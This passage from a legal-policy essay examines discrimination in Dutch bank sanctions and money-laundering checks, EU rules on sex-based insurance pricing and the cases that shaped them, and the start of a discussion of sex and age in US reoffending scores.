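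Unlike country checks, sanctions checks compare the names in a payment with names on a list. The software allows for spelling variations, so a partial match is enough to flag the payment. An employee then decides whether to hold it and question the customer. The comparison is simple when the name belongs to the bank's own customer, because the bank knows her date of birth, but it usually knows nothing else about the other people named in a payment.

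In July 2024 the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (the Dutch human rights institute) ruled against ING in two such cases. The Human Rights Board's *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024), an English version of the College's press release, describes both. In one case, a man transferred €100 from his account at another bank to his ING account and put his brother's Arabic-sounding surname in the description. ING blocked the transfer and asked for the brother's full name, address and date of birth, but would not tell him why. ING did the same with a later transfer, and he eventually supplied the details.

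The other customer was a woman whose husband has a surname that does not sound Dutch. ING blocked several of her payments because his name appeared in the descriptions, and asked for his details each time. Its policy was to ask only once about the same person, and it admitted the mistake. Her complaint never received a substantive answer.

The College found no direct discrimination, because ING did not select people by origin. But most names on the lists do not sound Dutch, so the method mainly affected people of non-Dutch descent. ING had to justify this, and it offered three arguments:

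- Regulators would punish it severely if it let a single forbidden payment through.
- It could not investigate every match before contacting customers, because there were too many payments and it rarely had information about people who were not its customers.
- Society's interest in enforcing sanctions outweighed the inconvenience to individuals.

Van Praag (2024), in *Sanctiecontroles*, reproduces the central part of the College's reasoning. The College accepted the aim of the screening and agreed that screening helps to achieve it, even though ING had no figures on how many payments it had rightly stopped. Van Praag, a professor of financial law and practising lawyer, finds this strangely lenient. The criticism seems fair, because the College normally demands proof that a profile works.

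ING lost on necessity and proportionality. The College could understand why a bank under strict supervision would not risk asking fewer questions. But the screening wrongly blocked many payments, mostly those of customers of non-Dutch descent, and shut these customers out of something they need to take part in society. ING had given no explanation for a long time and had been slow to lift a block. It did not convince the College that it had given enough weight to the people whose payments it blocked by mistake.

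This outcome is less clear than Kifid's exemption. ING still has to screen payments, and the College did not describe a lawful method. Some improvements are obvious, such as explaining the check and recording that a husband is not the man on the list. These would cost little and would not let more forbidden payments through, but they would not prevent the first block, which would still fall mainly on people with certain names. In February 2023, a single member of the College had reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case. In August 2024, the College also ruled against De Volksbank, which could not explain why a payment to the Palestinian territories had failed.

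The two settlements conflict less than they seem to, because the exemption covers nationality but not origin. The woman with ties to Panama complained about nationality, while ING's customers complained about origin. A bank could therefore present the same evidence of what its supervisor expects in both cases and win only the nationality case.

### Whether the law required ING's method

Van Praag thinks ING was partly to blame for its clumsy communication, but that the College's criticism really applies to the Dutch legislature. The finance ministry's guidance leaves almost no room for an acceptable level of remaining risk. A Dutch appeals court for business regulation ruled in 2021 that a financial institution may choose its own screening method, but only if it keeps the risk of a forbidden payment minimal. A bank that follows the guidance and the ruling literally will stop a great many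 innocent people.

Van Praag considers European law milder than Dutch law. The EU's Ukraine sanctions exclude liability for anyone who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching them. For instant payments, EU rules require a bank to screen its own customers daily but do not require it to check the recipient. He concludes that the Netherlands' stricter approach is a choice it could change.

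The point about instant payments is strong, since European lawmakers would hardly have dropped the check if they thought sanctions could not work without it. The point about liability is weaker, because a bank that deliberately never looks at recipients may struggle to show that it had no reason to suspect anything.

Some of the checks seem useless. Van Praag points out that someone paying a sanctioned oligarch through his sister would not put the oligarch's name in the payment description. When both banks are in Europe, the recipient's bank must already have screened him. Van Praag would check recipients only where there is a real risk, and accepts that a small payment to a listed person will occasionally get through. In Erasmus School of Law's *Disproportionate checks for people with foreign names*, he complains that banks harass too many people for the number they catch, though nobody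 can say how many they catch without figures from the banks.

### A cap that names nationality

Banks must know their customers' nationality to apply one of the EU's sanctions against Russia. Article 5b of Regulation 833/2014, in the 2022 wording that Kifid (2025) applied, forbids a bank to accept deposits from Russian nationals, people living in Russia or organisations established there if the customer's deposits at that bank total more than €100,000. The limit does not apply to nationals of an EU country or to people with a temporary or permanent residence permit from one.

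DNB's distinction doesn't protect customers here, because Russian nationality alone triggers the deposit cap unless the customer qualifies for an exception. A Dutch citizen who sends money to Moscow has no cap on her deposits, but since January 2026 her payments have involved a country on the EU's money-laundering list.

The exceptions narrow the rule to Russians without an established legal tie to the EU, but they depend on paperwork. ING blocked incoming payments to a Russian customer in the Netherlands on 23 September 2024, when his temporary permit expired and he was over the limit. He blamed delays at the immigration service. He sent ING his new permit on 9 October, and the bank lifted the block the next day. ING had written to him about the rule once, in April 2022.

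He claimed €3,700 and argued that the block was disproportionate. Kifid rejected the claim in a non-binding decision because the regulation leaves "no room" for a proportionality test. The exemption is strongest here because the legislature has named the attribute, set the amount and written the exceptions. ING could still apply the cap considerately. It had left outgoing payments open so that he could pay his bills, and it now warns customers before their permits expire.

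A fixed rule still needs interpretation. ING counts every payment into the account since February 2022, so a Russian without a permit who receives €4,000 a month reaches the limit after 25 months, even if he spends it all and never has more than €4,000 in the account. "Total value of deposits" could also mean the money a customer holds at one time, and he would then stay far below the limit. Kifid found ING's policy consistent with the regulation but did not discuss this alternative. For anyone whose permit has lapsed, the choice between the two readings matters more than a proportionality test would.

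### Sensitive data, software and explanations

The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of the new regulation, addresses some of what went wrong at ING. It lets banks use sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to prevent money laundering or terrorist financing. Such data include ethnic origin and religion, which a bank can often infer from payments, such as a donation to a mosque. The bank must tell customers that it may use such data and ensure that the data are accurate and secure. It may not use them to make decisions that would lead to "biased and discriminatory outcomes".

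This ban applies only to decisions based on the sensitive data. European privacy law does not class nationality or place of birth as sensitive, and a payment's destination is not sensitive in itself. A score based on these three factors could therefore disadvantage an ethnic group without breaching this part of Article 76. A customer who challenged the score would have to rely on ordinary equal-treatment law, which allows such a disadvantage if it is objectively justified.

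The article also allows automated decisions, including decisions by AI systems, if the software uses only data that the bank collected for its customer checks. A person must be meaningfully involved in any decision to accept or refuse a customer, end a relationship, carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or make the checks stricter or lighter. If software moves the nurse from the first section into a stricter category, a person must assess whether the change is right. If it only holds one of her payments for an hour, the article may not require anyone to review the hold, because a payment by an existing customer does not count as a one-off transaction.

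Banks can also easily meet the requirement in a superficial way. An analyst who confirms two hundred alerts in an afternoon is involved in every decision but has little time to consider each one.

Finally, customers may ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. This would have given ING's two customers a clear right to the answer they kept requesting. However, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities need not explain the report, so a customer who hears nothing may be unable to tell whether the bank has reported her or just failed to answer.

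### What customers experience and what supervisors found

According to the Human Rights Board's press release, 9% of people in the Netherlands suspected that a financial institution had discriminated against them in the previous two years. Among people with a non-Western migration background, the figure was 32%. These figures count suspicions, so they do not show how many people the banks treated unlawfully. Few people with such suspicions complain to the banks.

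Individual accounts help explain the gap. A participant in KPMG's (2024) research for the finance ministry asked his bank for an explanation and was told that it could not give him one because he knew nothing about the law. Another said that when the people he represented raised money for charities, it was often linked to Hamas, especially during Ramadan. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that one man's Russian wife had to explain her "relationship" with a supermarket and say whether she could prove that she bought groceries there, although no list of high-risk countries requires such questions.

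ING apologised in May 2025 and promised to ask fewer questions, communicate better and adapt its services for social and religious organisations. It acknowledged that it had overlooked customs such as the use of cash during religious holidays. An alert about cash may have a neutral origin, but a bank that does not know when its customers give cash as presents will keep treating holiday gifts as suspicious.

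The two financial supervisors have since examined how banks deal with discrimination. In September 2025 DNB reported on questionnaires from 26 banks and 13 payment firms. It had asked the banks to rate the risk of discrimination in 13 processes on a scale from 1 to 5. The banks most often rated the stricter checks and customer communication as risky. Nearly half of the banks had taken no measures based on their analysis.

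The most common remedies were better letters, staff training and new wording in policies. DNB welcomed them but noted that a friendlier conversation cannot correct a bias that arose before the bank contacted the customer. Many banks also saw human judgement as the main danger and automation as safer, although an algorithm can disadvantage a group even if no employee is prejudiced.

About half of the banks had changed their sanctions policies, while the great majority had changed their money laundering policies. Some said that sanctions law left them little room to change their sanctions policies, and DNB agreed that it allows less adjustment to risk than the Wwft does. This supports part of ING's defence. The government is revising the Sanctions Act of 1977, partly to solve this problem.

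The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) supervises how financial firms treat their customers but, like DNB, does not enforce the ban on discrimination. For the AFM's *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026), published in May, five banks rated themselves on five expectations, such as whether they actively collect complaints. The AFM compared the ratings with documents and visited the banks. All five acknowledged that customers experience discrimination, most of them only after some time. Directors had first attributed it to the behaviour of individual employees and only later to their own decisions and procedures.

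That is real progress in a short time, but both supervisors studied policies and organisation. Neither compared how often banks stop customers of different origins, so their reports cannot show whether the nurse is less likely to face a check than she was in 2023. The AFM notes that few objective measures exist. The Dutch Banking Association has been working on an industry standard for preventing discrimination under both laws, which is to cover geographical risk and contact with customers. A standard could at least stop one bank from requesting payslips over a €300 transfer that another bank would not question.

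### Objections to nationality and birthplace as risk factors

The Dutch government published a bill in July 2025 to implement the new European rules. In a letter to the finance minister dated 21 August, *Implementatiewet ter voorkoming van witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2025), the College voor de Rechten van de Mens objects that the bill hardly mentions discrimination and asks for a general duty to prevent it. The College is particularly worried about nationality, place of birth and geographical area, because banks could use these in ways that disadvantage people by ethnic origin. It writes that it is already illegal to use criteria that subject people with a migration background to stricter checks but do little to prevent money laundering.

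The regulation requires banks to collect nationality and place of birth in most cases, although the letter describes the new rules as allowing it. A Dutch statute cannot change that requirement. National law can still affect how banks use the data, which is the College's main concern.

Ministers had promised that checks would concentrate on the highest risks and spare large groups of customers. The College doubts that this will prevent discrimination, and the invented bank from the first section illustrates why. It stops 500 customers a month, 400 of whom are among the 2,000 with roots in the listed country. Suppose better targeting cuts the total to 200, including 190 with such roots. Their chance of being stopped falls from 20% to 9.5%, so 210 fewer of them are stopped each month. But the measured disparity grows, because they were 40 times as likely to be stopped as the average customer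 and are now almost 48 times as likely. Whether the new system is fairer depends on how many of the remaining stops uncover laundering.

The College also asks for a ban on "de-risking", which it defines as refusing customers or imposing unreasonable administrative obstacles on them because of a high risk profile. It argues that a profile is an estimate of probability and can never amount to reasonable suspicion of guilt, so the bank should respond to a high risk by investigating the facts. This argument is convincing where the bank could investigate but prefers not to. A ban cannot help a customer whose money the bank has tried in good faith but failed to trace, because the regulation then requires the bank to refuse her. It would therefore lead to disputes about whether the bank had tried hard enough, as in the Panama case.

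Banks also have practical difficulty proving that a country factor is suitable, because they need to know how many of their alerts led to an actual case of laundering. Banks, supervisors, the financial intelligence unit and prosecutors each hold part of that information. The College points out that banks cannot judge their own criteria if they never learn what happened to the people they selected. It wants the authorities to share data for this purpose too, within the limits of privacy law.

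The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority must issue one set of guidelines on risks linked to regions outside the EU and another for the customers most affected by de-risking. Both are due by 10 July 2027, the month banks must start applying the regulation.

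## Sex in insurance prices and pensions

EU law used to permit insurers to charge men and women different prices but never required it, whereas banks that question payments to listed countries are often following a legal requirement. Since 21 December 2012, EU law has forbidden insurers to price new policies differently for men and women. Insurers still use sex in other calculations, such as how much money to hold for future claims. The same company may therefore need to know a customer's sex for those calculations but have to ignore it when quoting a price.

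### Why insurers use sex, and what "actuarially fair" means

An insurer sets a price before it knows what a customer will cost, so it estimates the cost from the records of similar people. Women live longer than men on average, men cause more serious traffic accidents, and women use more medical services. Kokott (2010) gives these as the main examples in the leading European case, *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*. The consultancy Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* (2018) found that such differences explained the price gaps between men and women in several EU countries.

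Before the ban, which sex paid more depended on the product. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) report in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* that women generally paid less than men for term life insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within a set period, and that young women paid less than young men for car insurance. But women received less each month than men from an annuity, which turns savings into an income for life.

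A price is actuarially fair if it equals the claims that the insurer expects to pay, leaving aside its costs and profit. For an annuity, U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) describes the calculation, which in symbols is:

- Value of the annuity = Σ B × v(t) × p(t)

Here B is the monthly payment, v(t) is today's value of one euro paid in month t, and p(t) is the probability that the customer will still be alive to receive it. The probabilities come from a mortality table, which lists the chance of dying at each age.

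Suppose 65-year-olds each pay an insurer €180,000 in return for an income for life. Men live another 15 years on average and women another 18. (These figures are invented and ignore interest.) If the insurer uses a different life table for each sex, a man gets €1,000 a month and a woman €833. If it uses a single table for equal numbers of men and women, everyone gets €909.

An insurer can set prices so that it expects to pay out exactly what it took in, whether or not it sorts customers by sex. A price is therefore actuarially fair only relative to the groups the insurer has chosen, and actuarial fairness cannot be used to decide whether insurers should group people by sex. The companies in *Norris* sorted people of the same age by sex alone and ignored smoking, drinking, weight, medical history and family history. A man who smoked got the same monthly payment as a man who had never smoked,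 although the non-smoker would probably collect it for longer.

### A permission with conditions

Directive 2004/113 requires equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services. Under Article 5(1), using sex as a factor must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals in contracts signed after 21 December 2007.

Article 5(2) allowed a member state to decide, before that date, to make an exception and permit "proportionate differences" where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate data supported this. The state had to ensure that the data were published and kept up to date, and review its decision after five years. Costs related to pregnancy and maternity could not affect prices in any case, although only women incur them.

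The EU allowed member states to make this exception, and they in turn allowed insurers to use it. Insurers could still charge men and women the same. Every member state let insurers use sex as a factor in life insurance by 2011, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), but some, including Belgium and the Netherlands, did not allow it in car insurance.

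The Commission's original proposal did not include the exception and called sex-based premiums incompatible with equal treatment. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote, added the exception later. Before the Court of Justice, the Commission defended it as an expression of equal treatment. Kokott complains that the Commission could not plausibly explain its change of mind.

### Kokott's argument: sex stands in for behaviour

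The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged a Belgian law that used the exception for life insurance. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception was valid. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, whose role was to propose a ruling before the judges decided, advised them to strike down the exception.

Kokott accepted that insurers have to assess people in groups, since nobody can predict exactly when one customer will die or crash, but she objected to grouping them by sex. A health insurer could not charge some people more on the grounds that their skin colour carries a higher risk of skin cancer, and she saw no reason to protect people less against sex discrimination than against race discrimination. Sex, like race, is a trait that people do not choose, and unlike age, it does not change over a lifetime.

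Life expectancy also depends on work, diet, smoking, sport and family circumstances. She argued that, as men's and women's roles have grown more alike, behaviour that affects health no longer follows clearly from sex. An insurer that charges by sex is using it as a "substitute criterion" for habits that are harder to record and check. Direct discrimination is justified only if it is certain that relevant differences between men and women make it necessary, and a statistical association does not establish this. Convenience and the risk of higher premiums for some customers do not justify it either.

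The point about social change is the weaker part of this argument. Kokott gives no figures to show that the gap in life expectancy has closed, and an insurer needs only a correlation, whatever its cause. If women live longer because fewer of them smoke, sex still predicts how long an annuity will run until the insurer asks about smoking. Her point about certainty does not depend on the size of the gap. She argues that even a correct average is the wrong kind of reason for treating someone worse because of their sex, and better data would not refute that argument.

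### The Court's narrower ground

The judges agreed with the result but avoided most of this reasoning. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, decided on 1 March 2011 and usually called *Test-Achats*, proceeds in four steps:

1. EU lawmakers may choose when to act against discrimination, but once they act, the measure must serve its aim coherently. Transitional periods and exceptions of limited scope are acceptable.
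2. The directive's aim in insurance was equal premiums and benefits, and its preamble describes anything else as an exemption. It therefore assumes that men and women are in comparable situations.
3. Article 5(2) told member states to review their exemptions but never to end them, so unequal prices could continue indefinitely.
4. An exemption without a time limit works against the directive's own aim, and it is incompatible with the guarantees of sex equality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

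The Court declared Article 5(2) invalid from 21 December 2012, five years after the directive's original deadline. Kokott had proposed a three-year transition, after which existing contracts would also have had to change. The European Commission reads the rule as covering only new contracts. Under that reading, an offer accepted on 22 December 2012 had to be priced equally for men and women, but an older policy that renewed automatically that day could keep its old price.

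The ruling depends mostly on step 2. The Council had argued that men and women are not always comparable customers, because their risks differ. The Court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the law, and this law's purpose was equal premiums. *Client briefing on testachats case judgment* (2011), by the law firm Clifford Chance, points out that the judges never said whether they thought the premise was correct.

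On this reasoning, lawmakers might have kept sex-based premiums if they had never promised equal ones. The Commission makes a similar distinction for age and disability. A proposed directive on those grounds would have treated 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds as different cases for life insurance from the start, so it would have contained no exemption that needed an end date. It is odd for a fundamental right to depend so heavily on how a legislature words its preamble. Lawmakers would have found it harder to avoid Kokott's argument through careful drafting, although even she accepted that the Council could have left insurance out of the directive.

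### Manhart and Norris: pensions in the United States

American judges had considered the same statistics more than thirty years earlier. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees, and paid men and women with the same salary and service the same monthly pension. Because the women would live a few years longer on average, the department made them contribute 14.84% more from their wages. One woman had contributed $18,171.40, including interest, while a man in her position would have contributed $12,843.53.

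Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay or conditions because of sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women as a class live longer than men but held that the Act protects individuals. The department had required women to make larger pension contributions than men, which reduced their take-home pay. Many women die earlier than the average man, and they received no extra benefit in retirement to make up for the lower pay.

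The invented annuity illustrates this complaint. If a man and a woman each pay €180,000 and both die at 80, separate tables for men and women mean that he has received all €180,000 back and she has received €150,000, solely because of their sex.

The department replied that it had charged for longevity, not for sex. The Court answered that the department had taken no factor other than sex into account. It also noted that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite baby, so the department's reasoning would also have supported pension contributions that varied by race.

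In *Norris*, Arizona let its employees put part of their wages into a retirement plan run by companies the state had chosen. Men and women who paid in the same amount got different annuities. Education Week (1983) reported that Nathalie Norris, who had $199.50 a month withheld from her salary, would receive $320 a month for life, compared with $354 for a man.

Arizona argued that the men's and women's annuities had roughly the same actuarial value. The U.S. Supreme Court found this circular, because the values match only if the calculation uses sex to predict how long each person will live. It also rejected the defense that outside companies had set the rates, because the state had selected those companies and invited them to quote separate rates for men and women.

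Chief Justice Burger, dissenting in part in *Manhart*, wrote that actuaries had used separate tables for men and women since at least 1843 and that it was irrational to suppose Congress had meant to outlaw them. Justice Blackmun observed that an employer can test whether an applicant is able to do a job, but nobody can test when an employee will die. The main opinion in *Norris* replied that tests cannot identify every job skill either, and it fairly read the statute as barring employers from using race or sex to guess at the skills they cannot measure.

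In both cases the Court protected pension funds from large retroactive payments. The Los Angeles women got no refund because other employees and pensioners would have borne most of the cost. In *Norris*, the requirement of equal benefits applied only to contributions made after the decision.

### The law today

EU and US law now have nearly opposite rules on when insurers and pension schemes may treat men and women differently. In the EU, private insurers must treat them equally, but Directive 2006/54, which covers employment, allows workplace pensions to provide different benefits for men and women when actuarial calculations justify them. The European Commission considers this provision unaffected by *Test-Achats*, because it defines such differences as not discriminatory instead of exempting them from a ban. If an employee takes a lump sum and buys an annuity without the employer's involvement,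 the insurer must offer men and women equal prices.

In the United States, employers must treat men and women equally in pension plans, but federal law largely leaves private insurance to the states. The U.S. Supreme Court said its pension ruling did not stop insurers from selling annuities priced by sex. An employer may also set aside equal sums for each employee and let retirees buy their own annuities on the open market, where a woman may still get a smaller annuity than a man.

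State rules differ by product. California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan are among the states that forbid car insurers from using sex to set prices, while most others allow it. Health insurance is partly outside state control because the Affordable Care Act, a federal law of 2010, forbids insurers from basing premiums for individuals and small employers on sex.

The United Kingdom wrote the European rule into its Equality Act in 2012. In a review of that change, HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019) recommended keeping the rule because EU membership made it compulsory. Britain has since left the EU. Leaving did not repeal the rule, because it is part of a British statute, but Parliament can now change it.

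### Where insurers may still use sex

The Commission's guidelines settle the conflict by applying the ban to the result for an individual customer, but not to every calculation that leads to it.

| Purpose | May a European insurer use sex? |
|---|---|
| Price or benefits of an individual policy | No |
| Reserves and internal pricing | Yes, for groups of customers as a whole |
| Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own losses | Yes, if it does not lead to different prices for individuals |
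| Advertising | Yes, but the insurer generally may not refuse a customer because of sex |
| Medical assessment | Yes, to interpret health and family history |

Medical assessment has to consider sex because the same fact can imply different risks for men and women. A family history of breast cancer, for example, raises a woman's risk by a different amount than a man's. The guidelines also allow policies covering conditions that affect only or mainly one sex, such as prostate cancer.

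The main reason to use sex in calculating reserves is that it helps an insurer estimate how much it will have to pay out. Suppose the insurer in the annuity example promises everyone €909 a month, expecting equal numbers of men and women, but 70% of the buyers are women. It will then pay out an average of about €186,500 per customer after taking in €180,000 from each. If it ignores sex, it may not notice the shortfall until the money starts to run out. Research that Aseervatham and colleagues cite also concludes that insurers should keep separate mortality tables for men and women even when they charge both the same.

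The Commission says insurers "remain able" to use sex when they calculate reserves in line with solvency rules, which permits the practice but does not require it. The EU's solvency rules require realistic assumptions and credible data but do not mention sex. An insurer whose mix of customers hardly changes could probably meet that standard using its own record of past payments, without using sex. An insurer that suddenly attracts many more women could not, so for that insurer the demand for accuracy has nearly the same effect as a requirement to use sex.

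American rules come closer to requiring insurers to use sex. States prescribe separate standard tables for men and women for calculating minimum reserves on life insurance and annuities. The model regulation that introduced the 2001 life insurance tables lets insurers blend the two versions when they calculate minimum cash values for policies priced without regard to sex, but it does not change the reserve standard. A life insurer that is legally barred from basing prices on sex would then still have to use sex to calculate its minimum reserves.

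The two duties do not contradict each other, because reserves determine how much money the company holds, not what any one customer pays. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Manhart* when it let employers consider how many men and women they employ when estimating the total cost of a pension plan. Advertising is harder to defend on this ground, because a company barred from charging men more for car insurance can still aim its advertisements at women and leave the riskier drivers to its competitors.

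### Whether other factors took over the work of sex

The European Commission also allows factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average. It may not base the price on the driver's height or weight. This test separates legitimate factors from pretexts, but it does not limit how much an insurer may charge for a legitimate factor. As with mileage in the earlier example, the charge for engine power can grow when the insurer removes sex from the model.

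Aseervatham and colleagues estimated how large this effect might be, using about 37,000 car liability policies from one German insurer. The policies date from 2011, before the ban, so the study simulates its effect. The researchers worked out how the insurer's prices depended on age, sex, engine power and other factors. They then recalculated prices twice, once by deleting sex and once with Pope and Sydnor's correction, which stops other factors from standing in for sex.

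Before the ban, men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women. The gap almost disappeared in middle age, and women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more than comparable men. The two sets of new prices were nearly identical for most ages, so other factors took over very little of the role of sex. The prices differed for young and old drivers, and most for young women. Engine power is a plausible reason, because the cars of men aged 21 to 25 averaged 78 kilowatts and those of women the same age averaged 59.

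Deleting sex from the model lowered the correlation between predicted and actual prices only from 0.838 to 0.836. The researchers take this as further evidence that other factors can easily replace sex. It is weak evidence, because sex hardly affected most people's prices. Only 2% of the men and 7% of the women in the data were aged 21 to 25, so a model could misprice all of them and still do well overall. The study also had too few claims to estimate the risks directly, and any mistakes in the insurer's prices carry over into its results.

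A director of AA Insurance told InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance* that the ban was "patently unfair" and had led British insurers to reassess age, occupation, postcode and car model. HM Treasury describes a more promising change, the spread of telematics, which insurers use to record how people drive and to charge safer drivers less. This is close to what Kokott wanted, because it measures the driving behaviour that insurers had used sex to predict. However, the Treasury's review does not show that the ban caused this change, and insurers had reason to want such data anyway.

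### What happened to prices and to the mix of customers

Before the ban, the British government forecast that premiums might rise by up to 25% for young women drivers and fall by 10% for men. InsuranceNewsNet reported increases of up to 30% for the youngest women, though a general fall in car insurance prices hid part of the effect.

The Treasury reviewed the rule in 2019 but could not establish what had happened to prices, because data were scarce and other regulations had changed at the same time. It relied mainly on interviews with insurers, trade associations and price comparison sites. They reported high initial costs but no significant continuing ones, and premiums had stabilised. This testimony is more credible because companies that had opposed the ban had no obvious reason to play down its costs, but it can't show who gained and who lost.

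Another worry was that equal prices would be higher than the average of the old ones. Oxera expected this, and Aseervatham and colleagues report that Oxera's earlier studies found such a mark-up in car insurance in Belgium and the Netherlands. They also cite research from the 1980s that found higher car premiums after Montana and Michigan introduced equal pricing. Insurers may add a margin because they do not know how many men and women will buy at the new price. If so, the margin should shrink as they gain experience.

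The best evidence on who buys insurance comes from Germany. Most Germans have public health insurance, with contributions that depend on income. The self-employed, civil servants, employees with high incomes and people in "mini-jobs", which pay up to €450 a month, may choose private insurance instead. Private insurers used to charge women more because women use more health care. The ban on pricing by sex therefore made private cover more attractive to women and less attractive to men.

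Huang and Salm (2018), in *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection*, used a yearly survey of German residents from 2004 to 2015 to compare the gap between men's and women's rates of switching from public to private insurance before and after the ban. They controlled for income, health, occupation and other factors. Over the whole period, 1.2% of men and 0.6% of women with public insurance switched in a given year. The gap narrowed after the ban, and it disappeared among the self-employed and people in mini-jobs. The effect was weaker for high-income employees. There was no effect for civil servants, probably because employer subsidies had always made private insurance the better deal for them.

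Since women cost more to insure on average, the change led to adverse selection in private insurance and improved the mix of customers in public insurance by reducing private insurers' cherry-picking. The study could not show whether private premiums rose as a result, because the survey measured them too imprecisely. The survey also recorded only 820 switches to private insurance, so the estimates for small groups such as mini-jobbers need some caution.

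### Insurers' objections and the replies

Insurers object that equal prices make one sex pay for the other. In the annuity example, each man gives up €91 a month so that each woman can get €76 more. In car insurance, young women pay more so that young men, who crash more often, can pay less. The Association of British Insurers warned in a research paper (ABI, 2010) that consumers would ultimately bear the costs of banning a relevant factor.

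The U.S. Supreme Court replied that all group insurance contains subsidies, without denying this one. Healthy employees pay for the medical care of sick ones, and unmarried employees help to pay for the pensions of married ones. People who eat, drink or smoke too much may subsidise the pensions of colleagues with more moderate habits. The Court said that "nothing more than habit" makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. The department itself had funded its death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer, with equal contributions from men and women, and had not considered this unfair to women.

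This reply works best for an employer's plan, which has never tried to charge each member the exact cost of their risk. A private insurer does try, so a customer may reasonably ask why it should count her age and her car but not her sex. The answer has to come from equality law, which protects certain traits, and not from the nature of insurance. The public also seems to distinguish between rating factors. Aseervatham and colleagues cite a survey in five European countries which found that people generally accept prices based on risk, but accept sex and age least as factors.

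Adverse selection is a more practical objection. At €909 a month the annuity is a poor deal for men, so some will keep their savings or invest them elsewhere. If half of the men leave, two-thirds of the remaining customers are women, and the insurer can afford to pay only €882. More men then leave. In the worst case only women remain, and they get €833, the same as with separate tables. The ban would then help nobody and deprive men of a product they wanted.

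Equal pricing drives away fewer people when leaving is hard. The Los Angeles department had charged men and women equally since 1975 and could point to no men who had left because of it. The Court found this unsurprising, since an employee would have had to give up his job to escape a slightly expensive pension. German drivers must have liability insurance, so a careful young woman cannot go without it unless she stops driving, and no competitor may offer her a lower price for being a woman. The objection to equal pricing is strongest for voluntary annuities, because neither a job nor a legal requirement keeps buyers in. Some economists cited by Aseervatham and colleagues think the danger of people leaving is generally exaggerated, partly because cautious people often buy more insurance and make fewer claims.

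Even if nobody leaves the market, equal prices can lead people to buy the wrong amount of cover. Geruso (2017), in *Demand heterogeneity in insurance markets*, studied claims data from a health plan and found that men and women with the same expected medical costs differ greatly in how much insurance they want. A single price therefore cannot lead both sexes to the cover that suits them best, and Geruso concludes that efficiency requires different prices for different groups. The finding does not depend on women being more expensive to insure, so better measurement of risk would not remove the problem. Kokott would answer that financial considerations cannot justify direct discrimination, which means accepting the loss of efficiency for the sake of equal treatment.

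## Sex, age and prior convictions in reoffending scores

A prison that ignores sex when estimating who will reoffend may keep a woman locked up for longer, just as an insurer that ignores sex may charge a careful young woman more than she is likely to cost. Some laws require prisons and courts to make or use such estimates, while another tells the US Sentencing Commission to take no account of sex or race in the federal sentencing guidelines.

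Lawyers use "priors" to mean a person's earlier convictions, while statisticians use it to mean a group's base rate. A man with no convictions has no priors in the legal sense, but a score that counts his sex still starts from the rate at which other men reoffend. Convictions at least reflect a person's own conduct, although a score also turns them into an average for people with similar records.

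### Laws that order a score

The clearest American mandate is in the First Step Act of 2018 (*Title 18* of the U.S. Code), which requires the Attorney General to rate every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high. Prisoners who successfully take part in approved programmes earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation, and these credits can move them sooner to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release. Those at minimum or low risk earn another 5 days if their risk has not risen over two assessments. Prisoners at medium or high risk can earn credits but generally cannot use them until their rating falls, unless the warden approves.

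The law requires the prison service to score people's risk of reoffending, but the provisions that require the score do not name sex as a factor. The service would break the law by ignoring sex only if no score without it were accurate enough.

A separate statute, section 994(d) of Title 28, requires the US Sentencing Commission to keep its guidelines "entirely neutral" as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status, but lets it consider whether age is relevant. The neutrality requirement covers the guidelines that judges consult at sentencing, not the scores that prisons use afterwards. As a result, sex may affect how much of a sentence a person spends in prison, although it may not affect the sentence the guidelines recommend. A similar split in insurance is easier to defend because no individual customer pays for the reserves, whereas the guidelines and the prison scores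 both affect how long the same person spends in prison.

Some states require reoffending scores at sentencing, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) lists several. Kentucky judges had to consider the results of a risk assessment, and Oklahoma used one to decide who was eligible for punishment in the community. Indiana's highest court only encouraged judges to use such tools. The Wisconsin court listed Washington among the states that permit scores without requiring them, although it also said that judges there had to consider a risk report if one was available. The court's descriptions of these states' rules don't mention a duty to consider sex.

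### What the federal score counts

The Justice Department's tool is PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It has four scales, which cover general and violent reoffending separately for men and women. General reoffending means any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years, apart from most traffic offences. To count as lower risk, a prisoner needs a minimum or low rating on both scales for their sex.

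The latest official review is the *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), published by the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency. It covers 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. It lists the points for every item, and race is not one of the items. The table shows some of the points on the general scales.

| Item | Men | Women |
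|---|---|---|
| Aged under 26 (over 60 scores 0) | 35 | 30 |
| 13 or more criminal history points (0 or 1 scores 0) | 40 | 40 |
| Serious violence in the past five years | 7 | 7 |
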